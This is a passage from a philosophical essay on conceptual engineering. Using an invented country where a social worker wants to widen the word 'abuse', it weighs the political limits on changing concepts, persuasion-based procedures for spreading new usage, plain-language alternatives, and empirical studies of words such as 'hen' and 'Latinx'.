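Queloz and Bieber call the reasons in both parts of their argument pro tanto, which means that they count against a power over concepts but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. Making concepts slightly easier to change might be worth it even if a society becomes slightly less liberal and democratic as a result. They think how far to go is a political question that philosophers can't settle by theorizing alone.

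They also make an exception for law, as they do for medicine, because a legal system has trouble treating people alike if every judge defines offences independently. They have little faith in a completely unregulated marketplace of ideas, because bad concepts might drive out good ones on networks full of automated accounts.

Where a society does give some body control over concepts, they require three checks. The body's power should be restricted to a particular domain. It should say openly that it is revising a concept, and ideally explain why. And its leaders should be accountable, for instance to members who can vote them out. The checks support one another. For example, if a medical association controls only what doctors write in their files, many people outside its reach can still criticise it in their own terms.

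The invented country could use these checks to let its family courts adopt the social worker's definition. A council of judges would publish the revised definition and the reasons for it, apply it only to court orders, and stand for re-election. This would be compatible with both constraints and would let a court protect the woman whose wages vanish.

The checks are harder to satisfy than this suggests. A revision meant for one domain can spread to others. Journalists report court cases in the courts' language, and after a few years of headlines many people may use the revised sense without anyone having argued for it. Accountability to the members of a profession also does little for outsiders who have to live with its categories. The carer with the dementia patient's bank card could appear before a family court, but she cannot vote for its council. An AI developer would raise similar problems,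 since its users do not elect its managers.

The demand for openness also has limits. It would be absurd to forbid the social worker to say "that is abuse" in conversation unless she announces that she is proposing a revision. The demand makes most sense when the speaker has some institutional power to get the proposal adopted, so a ministry or a school board should announce its revisions, but a neighbour doesn't have to.

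### Nimtz's procedure for changing usage by persuasion

The philosopher Christian Nimtz, whose work on implementation Kitsik criticises, grants for the sake of argument that a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering would be intolerable. But he denies that this shows a conflict between liberal democracy and implementation as such, because a ministry is only one method of implementation and he thinks he has a better one.

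His method relies on social norms as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines them. For her, a rule of behaviour is a social norm in a community if most people follow it because they believe that most people in their reference network, the people they look to in that matter, follow it, and that most people in that network think one ought to. For instance, villagers may keep up an inconvenient hygiene routine because their leaders follow it and insist on it. A few may have thought about hygiene and become convinced, but the rest need only believe that the leaders follow the routine and think others ought to.

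Nimtz applies this to rules of usage, such as "use 'abuse' in the revised sense". He assumes that the reformer has already made a strong case for the change. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Find a group whose members accept the rule or lean towards it, and to whom most speakers look in this matter or could be persuaded to look.
2. Convince the members of the group that people ought to follow the rule, and count on this conviction to make them follow it themselves.
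3. Convince most speakers to accept the group as their reference network for the word, and let them know that its members follow the rule and believe that one ought to.
4. Convince most speakers that the members have good reasons for this belief, and count on that to bring the speakers to comply.

The social worker might choose the country's nurses as the reference network. She would use her several hundred cases to persuade them at their meetings that the revised sense is better. She would then remind the public that nurses see more of what goes on in families than most people do, and explain that nurses use "abuse" to include the control of money and have thought carefully about why. The neighbours have not made up their own minds about the word, but they go along with the nurses' expectations because they regard them as reasonable. Nimtz calls this motive "oblique". A reference network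 can be a small group of experts or a loose web of ordinary people who each look to a neighbour.

Every step of this procedure relies on persuasion, not orders. Nimtz concludes that the procedure is probably acceptable by Queloz and Bieber's own standard, or at least far less dangerous than a ministry.

He also describes a coercive way that social norms can work, which he calls the "dark" template. A group of like-minded people agree that everyone should follow their rule and defer to them as the moral authority on the matter. They follow the rule themselves and agree that breaking it is intolerable. They then present themselves to the public as the proper authority and make clear how seriously they take a breach. Finally, they credibly threaten a public campaign of degradation against anyone who breaks the rule or doesn't defer to them.

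This doesn't require a ministry either, and ordinary citizens could start it. Nimtz thinks it may often work better than persuasion, and it might occasionally serve a good cause. But he rejects it as a procedure because it invites abuse and doesn't require anyone to show that the change is justified. He concludes that political risk depends on both the method of implementation and the particular procedure within that method.

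Nimtz is right about this, and it counts against Queloz and Bieber's more sweeping claims about a tension between liberal democracy and the aim of making implementation easy. But their conclusion is more modest. They want to keep conceptual change difficult "by making it require persuasion", and Nimtz's procedure does require persuasion. The two sides would probably agree about the social worker and the nurses.

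They would disagree if the procedure worked too well. Nimtz compares it to Bicchieri's methods for changing social practices, which have got people to build and use latrines, and he expects it to work even better for words, because people can easily change how they speak and change back. If he is right, and anyone who wins over the right group can reliably change what a word means for everyone, then groups that many people look to are worth capturing. A company or a party with money to spend on nurses' conferences has a better chance of capturing them than a social worker does. Shklar's fear extends to this power over concepts, even if nobody set up an institution to exercise it. If the procedure is less reliable, there is less to fear, but it also does less to solve the difficulty of implementation.

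Nimtz does not expect his procedure to work for every word. He thinks there is no group that most speakers would look to for the meaning of words such as "liberal", which political camps interpret differently. This is reassuring, because the democratic argument mainly concerns political words. But a word that the procedure does work for can become politically important later, as "abuse" would if the police gained new powers to act on it.

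### When most speakers follow a reference group

Suppose that two million people in the invented country adopt the revised sense because 20,000 nurses did. For every nurse convinced that the definition is better, about a hundred other people use it without having been convinced. Kitsik extends her objection about sovereignty to Nimtz's strategy because it doesn't involve consulting these people. She allows that giving them the arguments instead might be slower, more expensive and less effective, but she doesn't think this rules it out.

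Nimtz answers that Kitsik has misapplied her own test. She contrasts paternalism with rational persuasion, and he says his procedure persuades everyone, though of different things. The nurses become convinced that the revised sense is right, and everybody else becomes convinced that the nurses have good reasons and are worth following.

This is a good answer if the neighbours know what they are being asked to do. It is fine to defer to people who know more. Most of us call something a fish because biologists do, and could not defend the classification ourselves. A neighbour still thinks for herself if she knows that nurses have changed their usage and that the social worker wants others to follow, and can find out the reasons if she likes. The answer is a bad one if she only notices that all the nurses seem to talk this way now. Kitsik counts a reformer as consultative if she explains the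 aims and mechanisms of the revision to the people it concerns and leaves them free to refuse. Nimtz's four steps allow such an explanation but don't require it, so the social worker would have to add it.

The freedom to refuse is harder to guarantee. Bicchieri lists three motives for complying with a social norm: fearing sanctions, wanting to please others, and recognising that their expectations are reasonable. Nimtz's procedure appeals only to the last of these, but he admits that in practice some people will comply because they worry about the social consequences of being different. The reformer can't prevent this. The carer who sticks to the established sense may find that her neighbours start to wonder what she has to hide, and it makes little difference to her that the social worker never threatened anyone.

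Nurses know a lot about what happens to people who can't control their own money, but they have no special knowledge of when the police should be able to break down a door. The neighbours can reasonably follow the nurses if "abuse" is mainly a word for recognising harm. But if the word decides what the state may do, two million people have let 20,000 settle a political question for them, perhaps without noticing that it was political. That comes close to the problem with the ministry, although no government planned it, and it is a good reason to debate police powers separately from the meaning of "abuse".

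Persuasion is not always enough to make a campaign acceptable, and Kitsik thinks a campaign that uses pressure can still be acceptable. She compares two imaginary campaigns. In one, activists want people to stop using rape as a metaphor for losing a football match. They publish arguments, but they also unfriend people who keep using the metaphor and try to get editors to remove it. Kitsik thinks this is plausibly justified, because the metaphor encourages ways of thinking that are clearly mistaken and add to victims' suffering. In the other, activists want everyone to adopt Haslanger's definitions of "man" and "woman". They argue for the definitions too, but they also dismiss objections as a conservative backlash and lobby institutions to require the definitions. Kitsik is less convinced by this campaign, partly because of its methods and partly because reasonable people can disagree about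 whether the definitions draw attention to what matters most.

Her comparison suggests that although the risk depends on the method, as Nimtz claims, how much risk is acceptable depends on how contested the revision is. Few people in the invented country would, on reflection, defend a man who takes his wife's wages, so some social pressure against calling this "strict" might be justified. But people can reasonably disagree about whether a daughter who keeps her mother's bank card is an abuser, so in that case the social worker should rely on argument alone.

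### Why users should accept the concept

Even if the social worker stays within all these limits, a neighbour may ask, "Why should I use the word in the new way?" Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, calls this the authority problem. A conceptual engineer who recommends a concept has to explain to the people who would use it why they should let it guide how they think and act.

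A person can understand a concept without living by it. An anthropologist can know what the Sabbath requires and never observe it. Similarly, a judge could learn to identify without error which marriages count as abuse in the revised sense, but not regard that classification as a reason to do anything. The authority problem is about what would give him a reason to treat it as one.

Conceptual engineers sometimes answer that their concept is more precise or consistent than the old one. Queloz thinks this is a good answer in logic, where people already want precision and consistency, but not in general. He borrows Wittgenstein's analogy of a razor blade, which is sharper than a bread knife but worse for cutting bread. If infanticide were acceptable in some cases under a precise new definition of "person" but wrong under our vaguer concept, the precision would be a poor reason to change our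 minds. Showing that a concept has served some purpose in the past isn't enough either, because it may have spread by serving purposes we now reject.

His own answer is that a concept has authority for people if it serves their concerns, by which he means the needs, interests and aims that they have now and would still endorse on reflection. The engineer can then argue to each person that they have a certain concern and would satisfy it better with the concept than without it, so they have a reason to use it. The reason is pro tanto, since the concept might interfere with something they care about more.

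This argument works better for some people in the invented country than for others. A judge who wants to know which people cannot safely go home would probably do better with the revised sense. A survivor of beatings who wants the police to treat blows as an emergency might do worse. For the carer, it depends on whether the definition distinguishes her from a controlling husband. Queloz accepts that a concept can have authority for one group and not for another. He doesn't think this makes authority a matter of opinion, because whether a concept serves a person's concerns is a fact. But it does mean that people who reject a revision may have different concerns rather than be confused.

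Sometimes, though, disagreement itself gives everyone a reason to use the same concept. Queloz's example is a debate between the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams. Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Williams objected that some people do lose liberty when a fair vote goes against them, and that it's disrespectful to tell them they have misunderstood the word. In a society where people want different things, everybody has a reason to prefer a concept that lets the losers say what they have lost. Similarly, if the social worker's definition makes the carer's objection sound like an abuser's excuse, the definition is worse for everyone who has to live with people like the carer.

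This account depends heavily on the phrase "on reflection", which is meant to exclude concerns that people have only because someone deceived them and that they would drop if they found out. Queloz also discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society, who has a reason to care about being a "real man" because it keeps him safe. The concept has some authority for him, but it frustrates so much else that he cares about that he should use it only as a precaution. This seems right, but Queloz leaves aside what may go into such reflection. If the social worker decides for her neighbours what they would want after thinking it over, she treats them in the way Kitsik objects to. She avoids this by putting the argument to them and letting them say whether the concern is theirs.

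Solving the authority problem leaves the political limits in place, because a ministry whose first concept served everyone's concerns could still use its power to redefine the next word.

### Questions to put to a proposed revision

Suppose the health ministry of the invented country now proposes three measures. Hospitals would have to record control of a patient's money as "abuse". School reading books would use the word in the same sense, without comment. Broadcasters who kept to the established sense would lose their licences.

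- *Would anyone have to use the revised sense without being persuaded?* Doctors and broadcasters would, and to some extent so would pupils. If the ministry only recommended its definition, most of the questions about power would be less urgent.
- *Does the field need a single meaning, and does the power stop there?* Hospitals have to compare records, so they have a case. Broadcasters can disagree about "abuse" without endangering anyone, and their usage reaches the whole country.
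- *What could a worse government do with the same power?* It could do little harm with the hospital forms that it couldn't do already. With the broadcasting rule, it could redefine "protest".
- *Do people use the word to judge those in power?* They will if the police can act on it, and then the ministry should not be the one to define it for the public.
- *Does the proposer say that this is a revision?* The school readers don't. A page that gave both senses, and explained why people disagree, would repair this.
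- *Who can reverse the revision, and do they include the people it affects?* A medical council that answers only to doctors would leave out the patients and the carers.
- *If people adopt the revised sense because others have, what do they know about those others and their reasons?* It also matters what happens to someone who declines to follow.
- *Which of this person's own concerns would the revised sense serve?* The ministry should be able to answer the carer as well as the woman without her wages, and if it has no answer for the carer, it should change the definition or admit that it is asking her to bear a cost for somebody else.

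## Checking who gains and who loses from a revision

Even if the social worker's definition of "abuse" passes every check on power, it could fail to help the woman who goes without her wages, or even make things worse for her. In the draft paper *Plain Language Politics*, Flanigan and Davis (2022) expect such results so often that they think people should not engage in amelioration in politics at all. They object that it is counterproductive, gives elites unequal influence, and disrespects people who use words differently.

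### The complaints against amelioration

According to Flanigan and Davis, the reformer faces a dilemma. If the revised concept is close to the one people already have, her efforts are unnecessary, because language tends to catch up with social change by itself. If it is very different, people won't adopt it. They borrow the philosopher Mark Richard's idea that people accept a new boundary for a concept more readily when it clears up some confusion in how they already talk. In a polarised country, they think, political opponents have too little common ground for this.

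They also expect a backlash. Moral language makes opponents less willing to compromise. People reject ideas they associate with the other party, including some they would otherwise have accepted. And most people, like the carer with the dementia patient's bank card, see themselves as good citizens, so they resent a definition that classes them as wrongdoers.

Most of the research they cite is about how people react to political arguments and party cues in general. It suggests that a backlash against revised concepts is likely, but doesn't show that one occurs. The dilemma also leaves out the cases in between. If the neighbours already reserve "abuse" for violence that keeps somebody subordinate, they have a reason to accept the revised sense even though they would not have reached it on their own.

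Flanigan and Davis base their complaint about elites on the premise that egalitarians object when some citizens have much more opportunity than others to influence politics. They argue that amelioration gives educated people more of this opportunity, and point out that conceptual engineers' own plans, such as Nimtz's, depend on winning over an influential group. They also cite research on dog whistles, coded political messages that only part of an audience is supposed to pick up. Some studies found that these messages increased racial hostility only among white Americans with college degrees. Flanigan and Davis suggest, though they admit this is speculative, that education may give people the concepts they need to understand such messages. Someone without those concepts might repeat a politician's phrase and then face blame for a meaning she didn't know it had.

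They also worry that correcting people's words can hide a disagreement without resolving it. They imagine James, a young graduate, and Betty, who did not go to college. Betty mentions that the man who cleaned her gutters is an illegal immigrant, and James tells her that no human is illegal. Betty doesn't want an argument, so she stops using the phrase around him. Her views on immigration have not changed, but James believes he has persuaded her and never finds out why she disagrees.

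The complaint about disrespect is that reformers implicitly deny the credibility or authority of people who use words differently. Flanigan and Davis call this gaslighting, because reformers make a disagreement about how to use a word look like a failure to understand it. The complaint is fair when a reformer tells her neighbours that "abuse" has meant control all along and that they have misunderstood it, but less fair when she admits that she is proposing a change. The social worker can tell the neighbours that they understand the word perfectly well and ask them to use it differently. If Richard is right, though, people accept a revision most easily when it seems to reveal what they already meant, so the more respectful approach may also be less effective.

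### Arguing for the reform in plain language

Flanigan and Davis want people to argue for reforms in words whose meaning both sides already share. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Identify the contested concept.
2. Stop using it, at least when talking to people who may understand it differently.
3. Replace it with parts that both sides understand in the same way, such as simpler concepts or a specific policy.
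4. State the moral judgement separately and openly.

The social worker would therefore stop arguing about the word "abuse". She would say that some husbands take their wives' wages, read their messages and decide whom they may see, that this is seriously wrong, and that the courts should be able to stop it. The survivors of beatings would not have to share their word with anyone. The carers could see that she was not talking about them, and a legislator could draft a bill from what she said.

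But people also use the word outside debates about laws. A woman wondering whether to leave her husband may never have thought of the wages, the messages and the visits as parts of one thing, and a friend who wants to warn her needs a word that sounds like a warning. If people used only plain language instead, the neighbours would go on calling the marriage "strict".

Flanigan and Davis concede that plain language has moral risks too. Debates in plain language may be more likely to reflect the injustices of the status quo, and may also favour powerful speakers. They quote Donaldo Macedo, who argued in an introduction to Paulo Freire's *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* that what counts as clear depends on class. Academics who object to "praxis", for example, have no trouble with "collateral damage". Flanigan and Davis answer that everyone should look for shared terms, and that elites should give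 up their own jargon as well.

The third step is also harder than it looks. Flanigan and Davis translate "love is love" as the view that the government should force religious bakers to cater gay weddings. Many people who put the slogan on a poster would deny meaning this, and some would oppose such a law. Telling people what they really mean is not obviously more respectful than correcting their vocabulary. The recipe would work better if speakers translated their own words.

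### Marital rape and coverture

One objection is that some reforms seem to have required a new concept. Flanigan and Davis consider rape within marriage. By their account, legal authorities before the nineteenth century had a concept of rape that did not allow for a husband raping his wife. These authorities thought of rape more as a violation of property than of a woman's body, and they gave a husband something like a property right in his wife. Wives apparently could not get protection until this concept changed.

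Flanigan and Davis answer with the history of coverture, the legal doctrine that prevented married women from owning property. Reformers publicised the harm it did to widowed mothers and appealed to men's self-interest, since a man who could transfer property to his wife could keep it from his creditors. Flanigan and Davis say coverture ended without any change in the concepts of property, marriage or woman. Because the same patriarchal institutions had produced both rules, they conclude that reformers could have changed the law of rape in the same way, for example by keeping the narrow sense of "rape" and defining a new offence for sexual assault by husbands.

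The dates make this comparison look weaker. In England, the Married Women's Property Act of 1882 gave wives the right to hold property separately from their husbands. Husbands remained largely immune from prosecution for raping their wives until 1991, when the House of Lords ended the exemption in *R v R*. Whatever persuaded Parliament to reform property law did not lead it to end this immunity as well. Self-interest may explain much of the delay, since a husband in debt could benefit from his wife's right to own a house but gained nothing comparable from her right to refuse sex.

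Ending coverture may also have changed the concept of marriage, in which case it is not an example of reform without conceptual change. Under coverture, a wife's legal identity was largely absorbed into her husband's, and a marriage in which both spouses can own property is quite a different arrangement. If that difference does not amount to a new concept of marriage, it is hard to see why ending husbands' immunity from rape charges should amount to a new concept of rape.

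But even the critics' best example may be partly a change of belief, which gives Flanigan and Davis some support. Matthew Hale, the seventeenth-century judge whom lawyers cited for the marital rape exemption, reasoned that a wife consents to sex once and for all when she marries. He did not rely on property. Someone who accepted his reasoning could already think of rape as sex without consent. To see that husbands can rape their wives, he only had to give up a false belief about what wives had agreed to.

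The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the concept had to change. Flanigan and Davis also set a demanding standard by asking the reformer to show that conceptual engineering is at least sometimes necessary for reform. Women living under the exemption had reason to prefer whatever would end it sooner, whether or not it was necessary. A separate offence might have protected them, but they would have had to report something other than rape, and a jury might have taken it less seriously. The social worker faces the same choice between widening "abuse" and naming a new wrong.

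Podosky, in *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?* (2022), uses a different example, the concept of family. This concept helps people organise domestic life, and in Western countries it used to favour a husband, a wife and their biological children. Many people now also apply it to same-sex couples, adoptive families and single parents. But Podosky, following Haslanger, says this acceptance resulted from activism and material change. Flanigan and Davis could accept all of this and say the concept was catching up.

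Podosky's main aim is to work out what conceptual engineering would have to be like in order to promote justice. He sets four conditions:

- People can deliberately get a large community to adopt a proposal.
- Adopting the proposal can change social categories themselves. He gives the example of people who classify themselves as non-binary, and so help to create a category that others can then belong to.
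- People can adopt the proposal for the right reasons, at least where the reasons are part of what the reformer wants to change.
- All this can happen without a high risk of harm.

Podosky thinks a theory that focuses on what concepts are for meets these conditions better than its rivals, because people can often identify a concept's purpose and see whether social life has changed. On Cappelen's theory, success depends on meanings that nobody can control. On Sarah Sawyer's theory, reformers bring a word into line with a subject matter that is already fixed, so they can't change the subject matter itself. Podosky is comparing theories, and he expressly leaves open whether the best one is true. His comparison shows that amelioration could promote justice, while Flanigan and Davis doubt that it does.

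The third condition does explain what went wrong between James and Betty. She complied, but not for his reasons. Podosky admits that complying for the wrong reasons may often be good enough for a time. For example, a neighbour who stops saying "strict" only to avoid an argument still spares the woman from hearing it.

### What studies of new words have found

Most studies of how people react when reformers ask them to talk differently are about new words or new forms of words, rather than revised senses of old words such as "abuse".

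The Swedish gender-neutral pronoun *hen* is one of the clearer successes. A linguist suggested it in a newspaper in 1966, with no noticeable effect. According to *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* (2025), some LGBTQIA communities began using it in the early 2010s. In 2012 a children's book called its main character *hen*, and its publishers joined a feminist linguist in arguing for the pronoun in the press. The heated and quite negative debate that followed made Swedish speakers aware of the word. *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language* (Gustafsson Sendén et al., 2015) reports that one of Sweden's bigger conservative newspapers printed *hen* once in 2010, nine times in 2011 and 113 times in 2012. The Swedish Language Council cautiously recommended it in 2013 but let public authorities decide whether to use it.

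*What do they mean?*, a 2024 review, reports that in surveys from 2012 to 2015, people were negative about *hen* at first and had become more positive by 2015. Attitudes changed faster than behaviour: people said they rarely used the word in 2013 and 2014, and by 2015 its use had increased by 25%. People on the left and people with less sexist views were more likely to use it. *Beyond She and He* (2025) describes *hen* as widely accepted today, and reports that it slows readers only slightly and doesn't seem to impair comprehension.

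The surveys followed a single country through a public campaign, so they can't show how much of the change the campaign caused. They do show that a hostile first reaction need not last. Flanigan and Davis would have correctly predicted the resistance of 2012, but giving up because of that resistance would have been a mistake.

Research on "Latinx", a gender-inclusive alternative to "Latino" and "Latina" in the United States, is much more favourable to their case. *The X Factor* (d'Urso and Roman, 2024) reports seven studies. In two of them, Latinos were less likely to support politicians who used the word. In four others, Latinos who opposed the word were less likely to support politicians who used it or were associated with it. The remaining study found that Latinos were more likely to switch to Donald Trump between 2016 and 2020 in places where "Latinx" was more prominent, measured by how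 often people searched for the word online (CommonWealth Beacon, *Study finds use of gender neutral Latinx by Democratic pols is costing them votes*). Those places may have differed in other ways too, so this result is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

Polls suggest that some politicians do lose support by using "Latinx", but that the word makes no difference to many voters. The California-Mexico Studies Center's *Why are we using a word that is preferred by only 2%* describes a survey of 800 Hispanic voters in which 30% said they would be less likely to support a politician or group that used the word, 15% said they would be more likely to, and 49% said it made no difference. MSNBC warned that asking people whether a word bothers them may nudge them towards saying that it does. It also cited a Pew Research Center finding that only 3% of Latino adults used the word themselves.

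The backlash against "Latinx" came mostly from Republican, conservative and anti-LGBTQ+ Latinos, who took the word as a sign that a politician wanted to include LGBTQ and gender-nonconforming people. Flanigan and Davis would expect people to resent the word as an imposition by elites, but Marcel Roman, one of the researchers, told CommonWealth Beacon that they did not find this, and that respect for the Spanish language did not explain the backlash either. If these voters objected to the inclusion itself, plain language might not have helped, because a politician who followed the four steps would have had to tell them directly about the policy they disliked.

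A revised term can also change minds even if it loses votes. In experiments, Latino adults who thought about what made them "Latinx" expressed more support for pro-LGBTQ policies than those who thought about what made them unique as individuals.

One reform can both help and harm the same people. German speakers who want to mention women explicitly can replace the masculine plural *Lehrer* ("teachers") with the pair *Lehrerinnen und Lehrer*. An editorial, *Language, Cognition, and Gender*, summarises several studies of such pairs. In one, the pairs made women more visible in an occupation, but they also lowered people's estimates of salaries in occupations associated with women, though not their estimates of competence or status. In another, Swiss adolescents who read the pairs saw smaller differences in success between people in different occupations. Readers of German newspaper reports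 also used more gender-balanced language when the reports did.

It is hard to say in which direction these findings would mislead the social worker. Opponents immediately notice a new word like *hen* or "Latinx" and can refuse to use it. A wider sense of "abuse" might spread with less resistance. But someone who hears a new word knows that she may not understand it, whereas someone who hears "abuse" in the wider sense may wrongly think that a man has hit his wife.

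### When an old word gets a new sense

Gibbons argues in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention* that giving an old word a new sense is especially likely to backfire if the new sense is meant to replace the old one. The two senses of "abuse" compete in this way, whereas "dogwhistle" can mean both a whistle for dogs and a coded message because nobody wants one sense to replace the other.

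People may misunderstand a concept, as in the example of the man who has supposedly hit his wife, or they may understand it well enough to exploit it. Gibbons's example of exploitation is "disinformation", a term that is useful for distinguishing deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes. Politicians can also use it to discredit opponents whether or not it applies, and the more they do so, the less informative it becomes. In the invented country, a husband might complain to a judge that his wife abuses him by hiding part of her pay. She hides it so that she can leave, but his complaint fits a careless reading of the revised definition.

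Gibbons also worries about credibility. If someone applies "trauma" or "violence" to things that others consider mild, people may conclude that she exaggerates and later dismiss claims they would otherwise have believed. Suppose the social worker says that a carer who locks the front door is committing abuse. When she reports a month later that a man has broken his wife's arm, the neighbours are slower to believe her. Their doubt harms the wife, who may have opposed the revision all along.

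Gibbons supports this last point mainly with published complaints from academics who thought that colleagues had misused words like "harm". These show that people get annoyed, but not how much they discount what the speaker says next. He thinks how likely such effects are is an empirical question, and he recommends case studies of successful and failed revisions. He thinks some ambitious projects have at least partly succeeded, so he doesn't share Flanigan and Davis's conclusion that reformers should stop. He thinks reformers should first look for a way to reach the same goal with a different word.

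Podosky suggests that combining control with good intentions may make the risk of harm low enough. Gibbons replies that all these problems can arise even when everyone has good intentions, but he concedes that leaving a concept alone can be worse than revising it badly. This matters for the woman without her wages, because the established sense harms her every month. We should therefore compare the harm a revision might do with the harm that will continue without it.

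Even a revision that everyone understands and adopts may disappoint its supporters. Flanigan and Davis give the example of reformers who want people to think of disability as a mere bodily difference rather than a bad one. This might reduce stigma, but it might also weaken public support for disability benefits. Similarly, a very wide concept of racism, on which people are racist whenever they fail to challenge unequal institutions, might make them complacent because avoiding racism would seem impossible.

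Some people will oppose a revision because they understand it, not because they are confused about it. Gibbons made this point earlier, in *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* (2022). Mississippi legislators passed a law that prevented makers of plant-based food from selling products as "veggie burgers". The legislators said the law would prevent consumer confusion, but the makers said it was meant to protect livestock farmers from competition. Both sides had a financial interest in how "burger" was defined. Other people have moral reasons to resist a revision, and some gain status within their own party by joining the fight, whichever definition wins.

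Better arguments will not remove these incentives, so Gibbons recommends changing what people stand to gain or lose. The social worker can do this for the carers by writing an exception for people who manage a patient's money for the patient's benefit. They would then have much less reason to oppose her. She cannot do the same for the controlling husbands, because they lose their control if she succeeds, and she shouldn't want to. We therefore need to know what each person would lose, and whether they were entitled to it, before we can count their loss against a revision.

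### Whether revisions come from elites

Flanigan and Davis describe reformers as educated people who correct everyone else. Podosky's doctoral thesis, *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance* (2021), describes nearly the reverse, in which marginalised people often develop concepts within their own communities and then try to get others to use them. When a marginalised speaker discusses what a word should mean, the other person's prejudice may give that person more say, and the conversation tends to end with the existing usage intact. The marginalised speaker may even come to doubt her ability to interpret her own experience. Podosky calls this gaslighting, the word Flanigan and Davis use for what reformers do.

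Who counts as powerful depends on the conversation, and a degree is only one source of power. James has an advantage over Betty because he knows which phrases educated people approve of, but the woman without her wages has no such advantage over the judge who tells her that a strict husband is not abusive.

Podosky's account counts against the idea that revisions always start with elites. The history of *hen* is more mixed, since a linguist proposed the word in 1966, but LGBTQIA communities were using it before the 2012 campaign. But Flanigan and Davis care about who influences the outcome, so the origin of a revision doesn't settle the whole complaint. *Hen* reached the rest of Sweden through people with access to printing presses and newspapers. A concept that starts among controlled wives may likewise reach parliament only through social workers, professors and officials. Each of them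 can alter it, so the wives might not recognise the result.

The social worker has listened to several hundred people with controlling partners, which is a good start. She should also show them the draft and let them object to it. She cannot treat them as speaking for all victims, because many survivors of beatings disagree with her. And even if every controlled partner approves of the definition, it doesn't follow that anyone may shame a neighbour with little schooling for using "abuse" as she always has, so evidence about where a revision came from doesn't resolve the complaint about Betty.

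### Testing the revised sense of "abuse"

The social worker could try her revision on a small scale and compare it with the alternative that Flanigan and Davis recommend, without waiting for philosophers to settle whether amelioration works in general.

Suppose she prints two leaflets and randomly assigns sixty districts to three equal groups. The first group gets a leaflet that says taking a partner's wages and choosing their friends is abuse, explains that this is a wider use of the word than usual, and makes an exception for carers. The second group gets a leaflet that describes the same conduct, calls it seriously wrong and gives the same telephone number, but doesn't use the word "abuse". The third group gets nothing until the trial is over.

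She should then count how many people with controlling partners ask for help, and find out whether more neighbours want the courts to intervene, whether people still treat a report of a beating as an emergency, and whether carers have become afraid to ask for support. She should look at these groups separately, because a leaflet that helps three hundred controlled wives but makes the police slower to respond to fifty beaten ones might look like a success on average.

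If the two leaflets bring in equally many callers, she has a good reason to prefer plain language, which puts less of a burden on survivors and carers. If the first leaflet brings in many more, because women recognise themselves in the word "abuse" and not in a list of their husbands' habits, then Flanigan and Davis are wrong about this word in this country. A few months would not be long enough to be sure. Swedes took about three years to warm to *hen*, and politicians who could gain from a fight over "abuse" might not notice the leaflets until the next election.

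## Asking whether existing usage has democratic authority

The social worker's trial can show which leaflet helps more people, but it leaves open whether she was entitled to use "abuse" differently from four in five of her neighbours. Some critics who lose the argument about consequences will still say that the word belongs to the people who speak it, and that in a democracy the meaning most of them give it should have some authority.

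### The counterproductivity worry

Queloz and Bieber, who want conceptual change to stay difficult, discuss an objection from an anonymous reviewer that they call the counterproductivity worry. Their liberal argument starts from the fear that powerful people will impose oppressive concepts on everyone else. But if such concepts are already widespread, keeping change difficult preserves them. If it takes thirty years to persuade the country's judges, the woman whose wages vanish will spend those years in a "strict" marriage.

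They reply first by separating the fear that a society's concepts have unjust effects from the fear that someone will abuse a power to control concepts. Shklar's liberalism is mainly about the abuse of power. A liberal of this kind can recognise that oppressive concepts are bad, but treats them as one product of abused power, "and hardly the worst". They then argue that a central power over concepts would be a poor remedy even for someone who cares most about oppressive concepts. People who are already powerful would probably capture it and use it to protect the concepts that benefit them. Even if reformers kept control of it, someone else could abuse it later.

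The argument about capture is the better of the two, because it starts from the objector's aim and shows that a ministry would probably frustrate it. If men who keep their wives' wages sit in parliament, a ministry that could define "abuse" might well limit it to bodily violence.

The appeal to Shklar is less convincing, because many unjust concepts don't result from anyone's abuse of power. On Haslanger's account of ideology, well-meaning people keep such concepts going by habit. Nobody designed the neighbours' use of "strict", and dispersing power won't stop a harm that thousands of people cause together without noticing.

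Both parts of the reply compare the present situation with one in which a central body controls concepts. That comparison gives us a reason to reject such a body, but not to defer to the established sense of "abuse". Similarly, we can oppose a state monopoly on newspapers without thinking well of any particular newspaper. The social worker who argues with her neighbours isn't asking for central control of concepts.

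Queloz and Bieber say that democratic procedures are genuine only if the power to determine the terms in which people think "is itself democratically distributed across society". They are thinking of the ministry, but the established sense of "abuse" also fails this standard if wives had almost no say for generations in what courts, newspapers and sermons called abuse.

### The best case for deferring to usage

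A defender of existing usage therefore needs an argument of her own. The philosopher J. L. Austin gave one in his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses". He thought our common stock of words contains the distinctions people have found worth drawing over many generations. Because these distinctions have survived a long competition, they are likely, at least in practical matters, to be sounder and subtler than anything a philosopher invents in an afternoon.

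Austin illustrated how fine such distinctions can be with two donkeys that share a field. If I shoot a donkey I think is mine and then find that it was yours, I have shot your donkey by mistake. If I aim at mine but the animals move as I fire and I hit yours, I have shot yours by accident. Most of us have never thought about the difference between these phrases, but we use them correctly and would lose something if we merged them.

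People who reserve "abuse" for violence may be keeping a useful distinction. A beating can kill someone within minutes, and if "abuse" means violence, a police officer who hears the word knows she has to hurry. A reformer who broadens the word might not notice this benefit until it is lost.

Austin's argument is about the quality of ordinary distinctions. To argue that they also have democratic authority, a defender can point out that usage has no single author. Millions of speakers settled what "abuse" means, and each was free to stretch the word and to ignore how others stretched it. Compared with a definition from a ministry or a philosophy department, this looks like self-government.

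She can add that people rely on each other's usage. A man who promised his sister he would call the police at the first sign of abuse had a particular sense of "abuse" in mind, and so did the people who drafted the country's statutes and insurance policies. Anyone who changes the word's meaning unilaterally creates problems for all of them.

People's reliance on a word's existing sense is a good reason to change it slowly and openly, but it has little to do with democracy. The same reason would protect any sense that people had got used to, including one that a dictator imposed twenty years ago, and it would protect the social worker's sense as soon as most people had switched to it.

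The argument that existing usage has democratic authority because many people shaped it depends on how independently they did so. If most speakers took the word from the same schoolbook or chatbot, very few people may have shaped its meaning, even if a million use it.

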